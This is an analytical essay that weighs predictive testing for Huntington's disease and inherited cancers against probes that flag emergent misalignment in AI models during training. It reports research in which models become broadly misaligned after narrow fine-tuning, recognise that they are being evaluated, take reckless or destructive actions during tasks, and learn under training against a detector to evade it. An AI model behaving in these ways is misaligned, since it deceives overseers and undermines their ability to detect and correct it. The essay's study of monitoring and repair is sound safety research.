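The women chose their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A woman who has preventive surgery at 45 must also have been free of cancer until then, and researchers who credit those earlier years to the operation will exaggerate its benefit. Earlier studies, including Domchek's, had found that removing the ovaries also lowered the risk of breast cancer. In 2015 Heemskerk-Gerritsen and colleagues reproduced that result in a group of 822 Dutch carriers using the earlier methods, but it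 disappeared when they corrected for timing and other biases. The protection against ovarian cancer is much more certain, because the operation removes nearly all the tissue in which that cancer starts.

Preventive surgery causes serious harm to avoid a cancer that may never develop. Kuchenbaecker and colleagues estimate that about five in six BRCA2 carriers would not develop ovarian cancer by age 80 even if they kept their ovaries. Removing the ovaries of a premenopausal woman brings on menopause immediately and ends the chance of a natural pregnancy.

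Doctors can be more certain who needs surgery in familial adenomatous polyposis. People with this inherited condition develop hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel, usually starting in their teens. Each growth has a small chance of becoming cancerous, but there are so many that bowel cancer is almost inevitable without surgery, typically around age 40. Doctors regularly examine the bowels of children in affected families, starting between about ages 10 and 14. They remove the colon when there are too many growths to manage, often in the late teens or twenties. Relatives who test negative for the family's variant can stop having the examinations.

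When Vasen, Möslein and colleagues reviewed the evidence for European guidelines in 2008, they found that at least half of patients who came to a doctor with symptoms already had bowel cancer, compared with one in ten or fewer of the relatives found through family screening. Part of this gap is lead time, because screened relatives are younger when doctors find the condition. But surgeons then remove the colon before those relatives reach the age at which the cancer usually appears. The operation prevents the most common cause of death, though some patients later die of cancers of the small intestine or other growths linked to the condition.

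### A benefit that waiting would lose

In all four conditions, doctors can act on the cause or its first effects before they do permanent damage. Later treatment can still help. The girl in Birmingham improved on her diet, and nusinersen kept babies with symptoms alive. But neither treatment could restore brain development or nerve cells already lost, and bowel surgery does much less good once cancer has spread. In the earlier formula, T is above zero and E is much larger.

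Before doctors offered a treatment such as the low-phenylalanine diet to people without symptoms, they also had some evidence that it worked in people who were already ill. Testing let them use it sooner.

A less certain prediction can be more useful in medicine if doctors can act on it. A woman who tests positive for a BRCA2 mutation has a 31% chance of reaching 80 without breast cancer, while a person with 45 CAG repeats is almost certain to develop Huntington's disease. The BRCA2 test is still much more useful medically, because surgeons can remove the tissue at risk but cannot remove the part of the brain that Huntington's disease attacks.

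### Treatments for Huntington's disease

Trials of drugs aimed at the cause of Huntington's disease are recent. The first trial of a drug to lower huntingtin, the protein that the Huntington's gene produces, was in 2015, according to HDBuzz's *A Brief History of HD Clinical Trials*. Before that, researchers mostly tested drugs for particular symptoms, or substances such as creatine that they hoped would protect brain cells in general.

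That first drug was tominersen, a short strand of synthetic genetic material, like nusinersen. The Swiss company Roche stopped a large trial of it in 2021, but a later analysis suggested that younger patients with milder disease might have benefited. Roche therefore began a new study to try treating people earlier. It accepted people aged 25 to 50, including those whose thinking, mood or behaviour had changed only subtly (Roche, 2022).

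Tominersen also failed. The Pharma Letter's *Roche drops two Huntington's programs after tominersen miss* (2026) reports that the drug significantly lowered both the harmful protein and neurofilament light chain, a marker of nerve cell damage, in a trial with 301 patients. But after 16 months, patients on the drug were doing no meaningfully better than those on a placebo. Roche ended development in July 2026. In the same announcement, it dropped a second drug, which animal tests had shown to be unsafe for repeated use (Gardner, *Roche scraps two Ionis-partnered Huntington's drugs*, 2026).

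So a drug can improve laboratory measurements without helping the patient, at least over 16 months. The trial is also evidence against assuming that a treatment that fails in established disease will work if started a little sooner, though it is weaker evidence about starting much sooner. HDBuzz's *August 2026* (2026) lists when to begin treatment among the questions that Roche's results leave open, along with how much a drug needs to lower huntingtin and in which cells.

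The most promising candidate is AMT-130, the gene therapy awaiting a decision from US regulators. It uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions that reduce the production of huntingtin. Surgeons deliver it once into the striatum, the region deep in the brain that the disease damages first. The operation takes more than 12 hours, according to the Huntington's Disease Association's *A glimmer of hope in the treatment of Huntington's disease*.

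In September 2025 its developer, uniQure (2025), announced that a high dose had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. The main measure was a composite score for movement, thinking and daily functioning, which falls as the disease progresses. Twelve high-dose patients lost an average of 0.38 points, compared with 1.52 points in a group of 940 people from Enroll-HD, a study that records the normal course of the disease. The 75% is the relative difference between these losses (1 − 0.38/1.52). A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.003).

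The comparison group is the main weakness. The company selected people similar to the patients, but it could match them only on what the records contained. People who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may also differ from those who do not. The American part of the study randomly assigned ten patients to a sham operation, but that comparison lasted only 12 months, and some of the ten later received the treatment.

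The four-year results, which uniQure (2026) published a year later, were less clear:

| | Three years, 2025 analysis | Four years, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| High-dose patients | 12 | 12 |
| Their average change in the composite score | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Average change in the comparison group | −1.52 | −1.61 |
| Estimated slowing | 75% | 44% |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.144 |

A p-value of 0.144 means that if the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

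The company argues that the 44% is too low. By four years, 53% of the comparison group's data were missing, and the people who had dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed, so the remaining group looked healthier than it should have. This objection is reasonable, but it can explain only part of the fall from 75%. When the company repeated the four-year analysis with the older version of the comparison data, the estimate was still only 54%. Also, if the same 12 treated patients were in both analyses, as seems likely, their scores worsened more in the fourth year than in the first three combined.

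Other results were better. On a separate scale of everyday abilities, such as working and managing a household, the estimated slowing was 60% at three years and 61% at four. An updated three-year analysis with 15 high-dose patients put the slowing on the composite score at 80%. Patients on the high dose also did better than those on the low dose, as expected if the drug works. Five high-dose participants had serious inflammation of the nervous system, but all recovered. Together, the results make some benefit plausible, but with 12 patients its size remains very uncertain.

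The US Food and Drug Administration appeared to turn against the trial's design in March 2026, then agreed in June that the three-year data could support an application, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*. It accepted that application on 2 November 2026 and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. The application did not include the four-year results. No regulator has approved the treatment, and HDBuzz stresses that accepting an application does not mean the agency has concluded that the treatment works. The company plans a larger trial with about 200 people. About two-thirds will have the operation, and the rest will have standard care.

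Other treatments are at an earlier stage. HDBuzz's *EHDN 2026 Part 2* describes brezosiran, a spinal injection that lowered the harmful protein in spinal fluid by up to about 64%. It is due to enter a large trial in 2027. HDBuzz's *Skyhawk’s drug trial takes flight in the US* reports that the first American patients took SKY-0515, a daily pill, in November 2026. It is still unknown whether either drug slows the disease.

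### Nobody knows whether treating carriers earlier would help

The patients who received AMT-130 already had early symptoms. Even if the treatment works for them, that shows only that T is above zero. The value of the genetic test depends on whether carriers would do even better if surgeons operated before symptoms began.

Spinal muscular atrophy gives a reason to hope that treating Huntington's disease before symptoms would help, since Huntington's also destroys nerve cells that no drug can replace, over many years before diagnosis. But a baby with spinal muscular atrophy may have only weeks before the damage begins, so doctors know when to treat. A 25-year-old with 42 repeats in the huntingtin gene probably has decades of good health ahead. The long brain operation needed to deliver the gene therapy AMT-130 would put those years at risk. AMT-130 also lowers the normal form of huntingtin,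 and nobody can yet know the effects of that over 40 years. A safe pill would be much easier to justify at that age.

Few trials have tried to prevent the symptoms of Huntington's disease. In one of them, PRECREST, reported in 2014, 64 carriers and people at risk took creatine or a placebo. People could take part without learning whether they carried the mutation. The brain scans were somewhat encouraging, but a larger trial in people with symptoms later found that creatine did not slow the disease.

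Prevention trials are difficult because healthy participants have no symptoms for a drug to improve. An older HDBuzz article describes a solution from cancer research, which is to record how long each participant goes before a defined event. It reports that this approach could test a reasonably potent drug in fewer than 400 people. Researchers could also measure chemical markers or changes on brain scans, which would give an answer sooner. Relying on those alone is risky, because the drug tominersen improved a leading marker without helping patients.

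Current research on Huntington's carriers far from onset is mainly preparation for trials of preventive treatment. A study listed by Veeva, which republishes trial registrations, follows young adult carriers to find the earliest signs of disease and the best time to intervene. Another study, PREVENT-HD, checks how reliable the possible measurements are. Neither gives participants a drug. In January 2025, NR Times' *Preventative clinical trials for Huntington’s could be reality within five years* reported that researchers hoped preventive trials could begin by the end of the decade.

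The Huntington's Disease Association currently advises people not to let the AMT-130 results influence their decision about testing, because nobody has suggested that a test result will improve access to the treatment. That advice would have to change if a trial showed that the treatment worked better when given before symptoms.

### Preventing the disease in the next generation

Carriers can use a test result to avoid passing the expansion to their children, even when the result cannot help the carriers themselves. With in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory can create several embryos and test a few cells from each, and doctors then transfer only an embryo without the expansion. Each embryo has a 50% chance of not having it, so four embryos give a 94% chance of at least one without it. Couples can also conceive naturally and test during the pregnancy, but they may then have to decide whether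 to end it.

In a 2012 study, Van Rij, De Rademaeker and colleagues reviewed 13 years of embryo testing for Huntington's disease at centres in Brussels, Maastricht and Strasbourg. The centres collected eggs 389 times from 174 couples. This led to 77 deliveries, about one for every five collections, and 90 children. At least 97 couples therefore had no baby from the treatment.

About 30% of these couples did not want the at-risk parent to learn the result, often to avoid the distress it might bring. The laboratory could still help them through exclusion testing, which checks only whether the copy of the gene an embryo inherited from that parent came from the affected grandparent or the unaffected one. The laboratory discards embryos with the affected grandparent's copy. Each discarded embryo has a 50% risk of carrying the expansion, the same as the parent, and nobody finds out whether the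 embryo or the parent carries it.

A known carrier's child has a 50% risk of inheriting the expansion, and an untested person's child has a 25% risk. If births were split between the two groups in the same proportions as the couples, roughly 38 of the 90 children would have inherited it without testing. This is true prevention, although it benefits the child rather than the parent with the mutation. Similarly, a developer might leave a flagged model as it is and correct the next training run.

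Exclusion testing leads some couples to go through in vitro fertilisation unnecessarily and discard healthy embryos. Half of the people at 50% risk do not carry the expansion, so their embryos were never at risk. Because these couples have chosen not to learn whether the at-risk partner carries it, nobody can tell them that they don't need the procedure.

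## What an early warning lets a developer do

The main medical use of a positive Huntington's test is to protect the next generation. A developer whose probe flags a model has more options, including retraining the model, stopping training, repairing the data, steering the model, running more tests or holding back the release. The value of an early warning depends on whether these actions work better before misbehaviour appears than after it. Researchers have shown that several of them work, but few have tested whether acting earlier works better.

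### Retraining on good data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure coding answers. Once it was broadly misaligned, they fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well and left a score of 0.5%.

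This result is good for developers but weakens the case for early detection. Repairing the model took only 2% as many examples as damaging it, and the team began the repair after the misalignment had appeared. In the terms used earlier for medical treatment, the benefit of acting late (T) was nearly as large as the benefit of acting early (E). The damage to GPT-4o seems to have been reversible, unlike the loss of nerve cells in spinal muscular atrophy.

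The repair was less complete than the scores indicate. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data on the original subject reverses more of the bad training, while unrelated good data mainly stops the misalignment from spreading to other subjects. They also warn that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

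*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect in an agent that handles both images and text. One round of fine-tuning on harmless responses lowered its misalignment score by 42%, from 70.7 to 40.8. Misalignment this persistent might be easier to reduce if treated earlier. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same repair to an early and a late checkpoint and compare the results.

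Developers can also correct a misaligned model while it runs by steering its activations, without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent whose activity fell more than any other's after training on bad advice. This latent is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply. When the researchers raised its activity again, misaligned answers fell below 1% across their misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent.

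Steering does not always work so well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data. When steered towards honesty, it was more honest than the original model on a separate test, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned.

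### Stopping the training sooner

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked at whether a developer could stop fine-tuning before misalignment set in. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and a matching copy of each on secure code, then repeated the process with a different random seed. At each checkpoint, the models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and another language model scored the completions.

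Seven runs, on five of the models, produced emergent misalignment, which the researchers defined as a statistically significant difference from the secure-code copy. For each run, they found the last checkpoint without such a difference. They then measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by that point:

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned |
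|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

The average is 93%, so in most of these runs the last part of training added little skill but a lot of misalignment. When training stops therefore matters, but Schreiber and Goldstein found the stopping point with behavioural tests, not a probe.

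A developer that discovers misalignment at training step 40 can load the copy of the model it saved at step 8, so it doesn't have to catch the problem as it happens. If it tests the model before release anyway, a warning at step 8 saves only the computing time for the remaining steps.

How well the method works depends on the task. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average 38.6% of the way through training, compared with 93% for code. No model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the test, since reckless advice to patients is close to the harm that the test questions measure.

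A checkpoint that passes the ordinary test may already have the tendency. The early-stopped copies of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 both passed, but they differed under adversarial prompts. The Qwen copy behaved much like the fully trained one, while the DeepSeek copy did no worse than its secure-code counterpart. A probe that could tell them apart, as the ordinary test could not, would help a developer choose where to stop training.

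Some companies fine-tune models through a hosted service that does not give them checkpoints. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They used the lower rate from the first step, so this remedy does not require an early warning either.

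### Finding the bad data

If bad examples caused the tendency, a developer can remove them and train again. A latent such as OpenAI's "toxic persona" could help find them. The developer would run each training example through the model, record how strongly the latent activates, and give the highest-scoring examples to human reviewers. Wang and colleagues propose this kind of audit because the latent's activation had already risen when only 5% of their examples were bad. They advise developers to prioritize checking data from near the end of training.

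The audit could also lead reviewers to text that resembles the problem without causing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced misalignment towards pretraining. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and compared the resulting models' latents with those of models trained on good answers. They chose about 30 latents per model from those that changed most, picking ones whose meaning seemed relevant, and steered the models with each one. About a fifth of these latents could make an aligned model misbehave.

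They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated these latents. The top documents were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text, or some feature of machine-written prose, apparently mattered as well as its subject.

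A developer who deleted every document that activated such a latent might therefore remove a lot of fiction without fixing the problem. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it added documents during fine-tuning rather than removing them from pretraining. The documents also came from a public collection that stood in for the models' undisclosed training data.

Vetter and colleagues also found that how much a latent changed did not predict how well it worked for steering. The best latent for early warning may therefore be a poor choice for correcting the model.

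An early alarm saves money when the developer has to start again with clean data. An alarm a fifth of the way through a training run saves 80% of the run's cost compared with discovering the problem at the end. That saving is trivial for a short fine-tuning run but substantial when pretraining a large model.

### Intervening during training

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which developers can use for monitoring and for what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preventative training. To stop a model from becoming more malicious, the developer adds the "evil" vector to its activations during training. Bad examples push the activations in that direction, but the added vector has already moved them there, so training needs to change the weights less. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model should be close to its original level of malice.

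Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise the change instead. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on bad financial advice until it became misaligned. By comparing it with the original and steering both, they found 20 latents that controlled the misalignment. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For the latents that rise with misalignment, the total that training tries to minimise is

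task error + λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the current activation of latent k, zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless a latent rises above its original level. For latents that fall with misalignment, the two activations change places.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to held-out questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers after the penalized layer worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

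The 20 latents also worked when the bad advice concerned other subjects. Across six of those subjects, an intermediate-strength penalty cut misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, the method balanced safety and task performance better than steering during or after training.

Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. A new search of the retrained model found other latents in the same layer that could also control misalignment, and adding these to the blocked set kept misalignment lower. Continued training had probably strengthened other features that had the same effect.

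Developers have to apply both methods during training, so they need to act early. But the researchers applied the penalty from the first step, without waiting for a warning. If the penalty lowers task performance by only 4%, a company could use it in every risky run, just as doctors give a cheap, safe vaccine to everyone without first testing who would catch the disease. A warning would be more useful if the penalty had larger side effects, because the company could then reserve it for the runs that needed it.

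### Training against the probe

A developer could also use the probe's score as a training signal and adjust the weights until the alarm stops. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study from Zurich and Tübingen, tested this directly. The model wrote answers, and a probe gave the activations at each token a score z, which was positive for harmful or dishonest text. The training penalty for each token was

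max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.

For harmfulness, the researchers used two small models that readily answered dangerous requests, one of which had been edited to remove its refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B and 100 test prompts that pressured a model to contradict beliefs it had stated elsewhere.

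The outcome depended on how the researchers handled the probe. In one version of the experiment, they kept it frozen while they trained the model. The penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations to the safe side of the probe's threshold but left the behaviour largely unchanged.

In the other version, the researchers refitted the probe on the model's new activations after every update, and harmful answers became much less common. Honesty rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of them, without loss of general ability. The gains in harmlessness also survived an editing technique that strips out refusals. The technique raised the ordinary Llama 3's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07.

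When asked how to make a bomb, one model trained with the probe gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and many others were garbled. The probe had penalised harmful answers without specifying what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

Critics object that training a model against a detector may make the detector useless. If the probe stops detecting a tendency, the developer cannot tell whether training removed the tendency or moved it to where the probe can't detect it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Genetic testing does not have this problem, because measuring a person's CAG count does not change it.

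Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, accepts the danger but wants the research to continue. He argues that developers already train models against imperfect measures of behaviour, and that nobody yet knows whether internal measures are more fragile. He worries most about probes that developers keep refitting during training, since this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If a model is trained against a frozen probe, he expects a new probe would probably still work.

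The September study supports his point about frozen probes but gives some evidence against his larger worry. After training the models with the updated probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch. These separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmfulness, the figures were 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models.

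These scores come from new examples of the kind the researchers used to fit the probes, so they are weaker evidence of whether a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells. The models were also small, and longer training might affect a probe as it affected Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 20 latents. A commenter on Nanda's essay adds that laboratories tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise. The sensible precaution is to keep at least one detector, preferably of a different type, out of training.

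### What the lead time saves

If retraining works as well after misalignment appears as before, an early warning prevents only the harm the model would do before being retrained. Suppose users notice ten days after a chatbot's release that it has become misaligned, and an afternoon of retraining fixes it. An early warning would have prevented ten days of bad answers. It would have prevented almost no harm if a routine behavioural test would have found the problem before release anyway.

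A developer who has just received an alarm needs to know whether to act on it. Let q be the share of alarms that are true. With G (the harm that acting early avoids) and H (the cost of a false alarm) as before, the expected value of acting is

q · G − (1 − q) · H

Suppose q, the chance that a flagged checkpoint is dangerous, is 0.33, as it would be for the Maryland team's monitor if 1% of checkpoints were dangerous. Suppose also that acting on a false alarm does 2 units of harm. If acting early on a true alarm avoids 10 units of harm, the expected value of acting is 0.33 × 10 − 0.67 × 2, or about +2. If it avoids only 1 unit, the expected value is about −1, and the developer would do better to wait. The break-even point is a little over 4 units.

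Whether an alarm is worth acting on can depend on the model. An alarm is most useful when the model's first harmful act can't be undone. A model that works as an agent might delete the only copy of a database or publish confidential records, and retraining it afterwards would not undo either. A chatbot that gives a rude answer does much less damage before someone corrects it.

G can also be large when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In that case, a developer who waits for a behavioural test to find the problem will first see the bad behaviour in real use.

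### More behavioural tests

The break-even point also depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer only runs another round of tests, a false alarm might cause 0.1 units of harm instead of 2, and acting is worthwhile whenever it avoids more than about 0.2 units.

Extra tests will not help much if the model recognises them too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model recognised evaluations at significant rates. The model did not always mention this in its written reasoning, so Anthropic also looked for it in the activations. It found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled real use.

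Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, to help check how far its behavioural results could be trusted. Suppressing awareness of being graded affected how the model communicated in coding tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives steering a model "to not think it's being tested" as an example of useful work with model internals. Steering used this way makes the behavioural test more informative and does not have to forecast anything itself. But it can have side effects, so a change in behaviour may come partly from those rather than from the suppressed awareness.

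The same system card reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while it carried them out. Detecting this representation could help investigators understand an incident or help an alarm interrupt one, but it would not warn developers before the behaviour began.

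### Delaying or restricting release

Withholding a model limits harm even when the developer does not understand the tendency and cannot remove it. The developer can also restrict access to a few trusted users, which gives a rare behaviour fewer chances to appear. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to take either step before doing so, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

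Anthropic has restricted several models in 2026, citing their capabilities. In April, it decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a large increase in capabilities. In June, it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 with added safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November models.

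A corrected version of Anthropic's June card put alignment risk at "very low". By September, the company had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

None of these stated reasons is an internal reading, and there is no known public example of an internal reading changing a decision about training or release. Internal readings may still have influenced decisions that companies did not explain. In February, Nanda described the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental and "non-load-bearing", meaning that Anthropic's conclusions did not depend on it.

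The formula suggests why a company might hesitate to delay a release because of a probe alone. Suppose an unnecessary delay does 20 units of harm. With q at 0.33, the delay is worthwhile only if it avoids more than about 41 units of harm. If further tests raised q to 0.9, the break-even point would fall to about 2 units. But those tests would usually raise q by showing the misbehaviour itself, and the company would then cite that behaviour, rather than the probe result, as its reason for the delay.

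## What it costs to know

Acting on a false alarm has downsides, but a correct result can have them too, even if nobody acts on it. A person who tests positive for Huntington's disease may live with that knowledge for decades before becoming ill. A developer whose probe flags a model instead takes on duties to the people the model could harm.

### How many people want the result

Before a predictive test for Huntington's disease existed, between 40% and 79% of at-risk people surveyed said they would take one, according to Timman's Dutch thesis, *Huntington's disease* (2005). Far fewer went on to take it. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 tests at 23 UK centres between 1993 and 2014 and estimated that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk had been tested.

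The estimate of uptake is T / D, where T is the number of tests on adults at 50% risk and D is the number of adults who were at that risk at some time during the period. No register lists everyone in D, so the team estimated it by assuming 12.3 patients per 100,000 adults and 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient, then adding the people who joined the group during the period. Studies that leave out these newcomers underestimate D and therefore overestimate uptake. A Slovenian study reported 44.7%, but it counted only the at-risk people identified in registries and medical records.

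Some people go untested without having decided against testing. Baig and colleagues point out that some do not know that a relative has the disease, and others cannot easily travel to the appointments or take time off work.

Clinics recorded reasons for about half of the tests, and people could give more than one. The most common reason was reducing uncertainty (70.5%), followed by planning for the future (57.7%) and giving information to relatives (38.3%). Only 9.6% mentioned hope for future treatments. So most of these people wanted something the test could provide without a treatment.

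### Serious harm was rare

When testing began, clinicians feared that bad results would lead to suicides. Almqvist and colleagues surveyed testing centres around the world for their 1999 report, *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, which covers 4,527 people who took the test. Five had died by suicide, 21 had attempted it, and 18 had been hospitalised for psychiatric reasons, a total of 0.97%. The risk was higher for people who were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history.

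All five people who died already had signs of Huntington's disease, so the illness may have contributed as much as the test result. *Critical periods of suicide risk in Huntington's disease* (2005) examined records of 4,171 people. Among at-risk people, 9.1% of those with a normal neurological examination had suicidal thoughts, and the rate was about twice as high among those with slight neurological signs.

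But the test result probably mattered too. Thirteen people without symptoms had one of these serious events in the first year, and 11 of them had received a bad result. If good and bad results were equally common and had no effect, at least 11 of the 13 would have had a bad result only about one time in 90. The centres could report only the events they knew about, so they may have missed some among people who never came back.

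Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington’s Disease*, studied more ordinary distress in 135 people in the Canadian testing programme, using questionnaires before the result and three times in the year after. The older marker test raised the estimated risk of 37 people and lowered it for 58. The risk of the other 40 did not change.

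People with a lowered risk were less distressed at every follow-up. Those with a raised risk were no worse than before the test, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. After a year, the people whose risk had not changed were more depressed than both other groups and had lower well-being. This is good evidence that uncertainty is itself a burden, although the groups were small and everyone had received counselling.

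In 2003 Almqvist, Brinkman and colleagues published a five-year follow-up from the Canadian programme. Average distress was lower than before the test in both result groups, at two years and at five. But 14 of 202 participants (6.9%) had a clinically significant adverse event in the first two years. The figure was 21.8% with milder events included, and such events were more common among people with bad results.

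### Who drops out of the studies

Gargiulo, Lejeune and colleagues (2009) found worse outcomes in a French study, *Long-term outcome of presymptomatic testing in Huntington disease*. From a group of 351 people who had taken the test, they interviewed 119 who had no movement symptoms, on average 3.7 years after the result. Of the carriers, 58% were depressed, compared with 24% of the non-carriers. The only predictor of depression was a previous episode.

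Gargiulo and colleagues had no measurements from before the test, so they could not tell how much of the depression came from the result. Some of it may have come from the mutation, which can affect mood before it affects movement. *Another Perspective on Huntington's Disease* reports that 54.1% of carriers without movement symptoms in the Enroll-HD records had a history of depression, compared with 38.5% of people without the mutation. But many of those carriers presumably knew their result, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes either.

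In the longest follow-up, a Dutch study, Timman's team enrolled 181 people at risk, along with many of their partners, and measured hopelessness on a scale from 0 to 20. Carriers were more hopeless a week after the result than before it. Their scores then fell for about 18 months, but by seven to ten years after the test they had risen above the original level. Their partners' scores followed the same course.

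The team also compared participants who dropped out with those who stayed. Eighteen carriers did not return after hearing their result. Before the test, their average hopelessness score had been 7.6, compared with 5.2 for the 61 carriers who stayed, and they had also had more intrusive thoughts about the disease. Non-carriers who dropped out did not differ in this way from those who stayed. Studies of how carriers cope therefore mostly follow people who were coping better before the test, and Timman argues that these studies have underestimated the harm.

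This is a strong objection to the reassuring results, but we don't know how much harm they miss, because nobody measured the 18 carriers afterwards. Only 24 of the original carriers remained at the end of the study. Their average age was 45, close to the usual age of onset in the Netherlands, so the late rise in hopelessness may reflect early symptoms or the decline of relatives. The partners' scores suggest that early symptoms aren't the whole explanation, since partners don't have the disease. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers would have to compare tested carriers with untested carriers of the same age.

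PHAROS, a study of 1,001 people at risk who had no plans to take the test, made such a comparison possible. Participants let the researchers analyse their DNA on condition that nobody told them the result. *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease* reports on the 104 who later changed their minds and took the test elsewhere. Depression stayed the same or increased after the test in 64% of the carriers among them. But at the start of the study, the carriers who later sought testing were older and had more involuntary movements than those who did not. Some may have sought the test because they were already becoming ill.

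### Distress after a good result

People who learn they do not have the mutation do not always feel better. In Gargiulo and colleagues' interviews, 27% of non-carriers had not coped well with their good result. In PHAROS, 44% of the people without an expansion did not become less depressed after the test.

The Dutch non-carriers felt much less hopeless at first, but their scores then drifted back towards the original level. Timman suggests that some had expected the result to help them solve personal problems or make decisions, and it did not. Their parents and siblings could still fall ill. Some couples came into conflict because the partner felt free of the disease and could not understand why the non-carrier did not.

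Over the long term, the better-than-expected news did help non-carriers have fewer intrusive thoughts about the disease and spend less effort avoiding the subject.

### Relief, planning and entry to trials

For *Predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, Ballard, Doheny and colleagues (2024) asked nine people at 50% risk to keep diaries while they went through testing in England and Wales. One woman wondered, whenever she dropped or forgot something, whether the disease had started. A man imagined receiving each result and found the two futures "superimposed on each other". Several expected a bad result to be easier to live with than continued doubt, because they could then plan.

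The participants thought a great deal about being ill in the distant future, but much less about the healthy years after learning they were carriers. Counsellors could use this finding, since people who picture only the illness are preparing for a small part of what a positive result involves.

Even a positive result doesn't show when symptoms will begin, as *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* notes. Still, people in eight studies often felt fear and grief before the test but regained a sense of control afterwards, according to a synthesis described in NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026).

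Some of the benefits are practical. Carriers can plan work, housing and savings around the illness, use the result in deciding how to have children, and join research that admits only people who know their status. That research requirement also puts pressure on people who would rather not know. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) quotes the psychiatrist Karen Anderson, who warns that trials may lead people to take a test that is not in their personal interest.

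### Choosing not to know

Anderson's team asked 733 of the PHAROS participants why they had not taken the test. About two-thirds cited the lack of an effective treatment, and about two-thirds said they would not be able to undo the knowledge. Most were not worried about the length or burden of testing, so a quicker procedure would probably not have changed their minds.

Learning the result is irreversible, which is a good reason to wait. Someone who declines the test this year can still take it next year, and loses little by waiting while there is no treatment. If a treatment for people without symptoms became available, waiting would delay its benefits, and the argument for not knowing would be much weaker.

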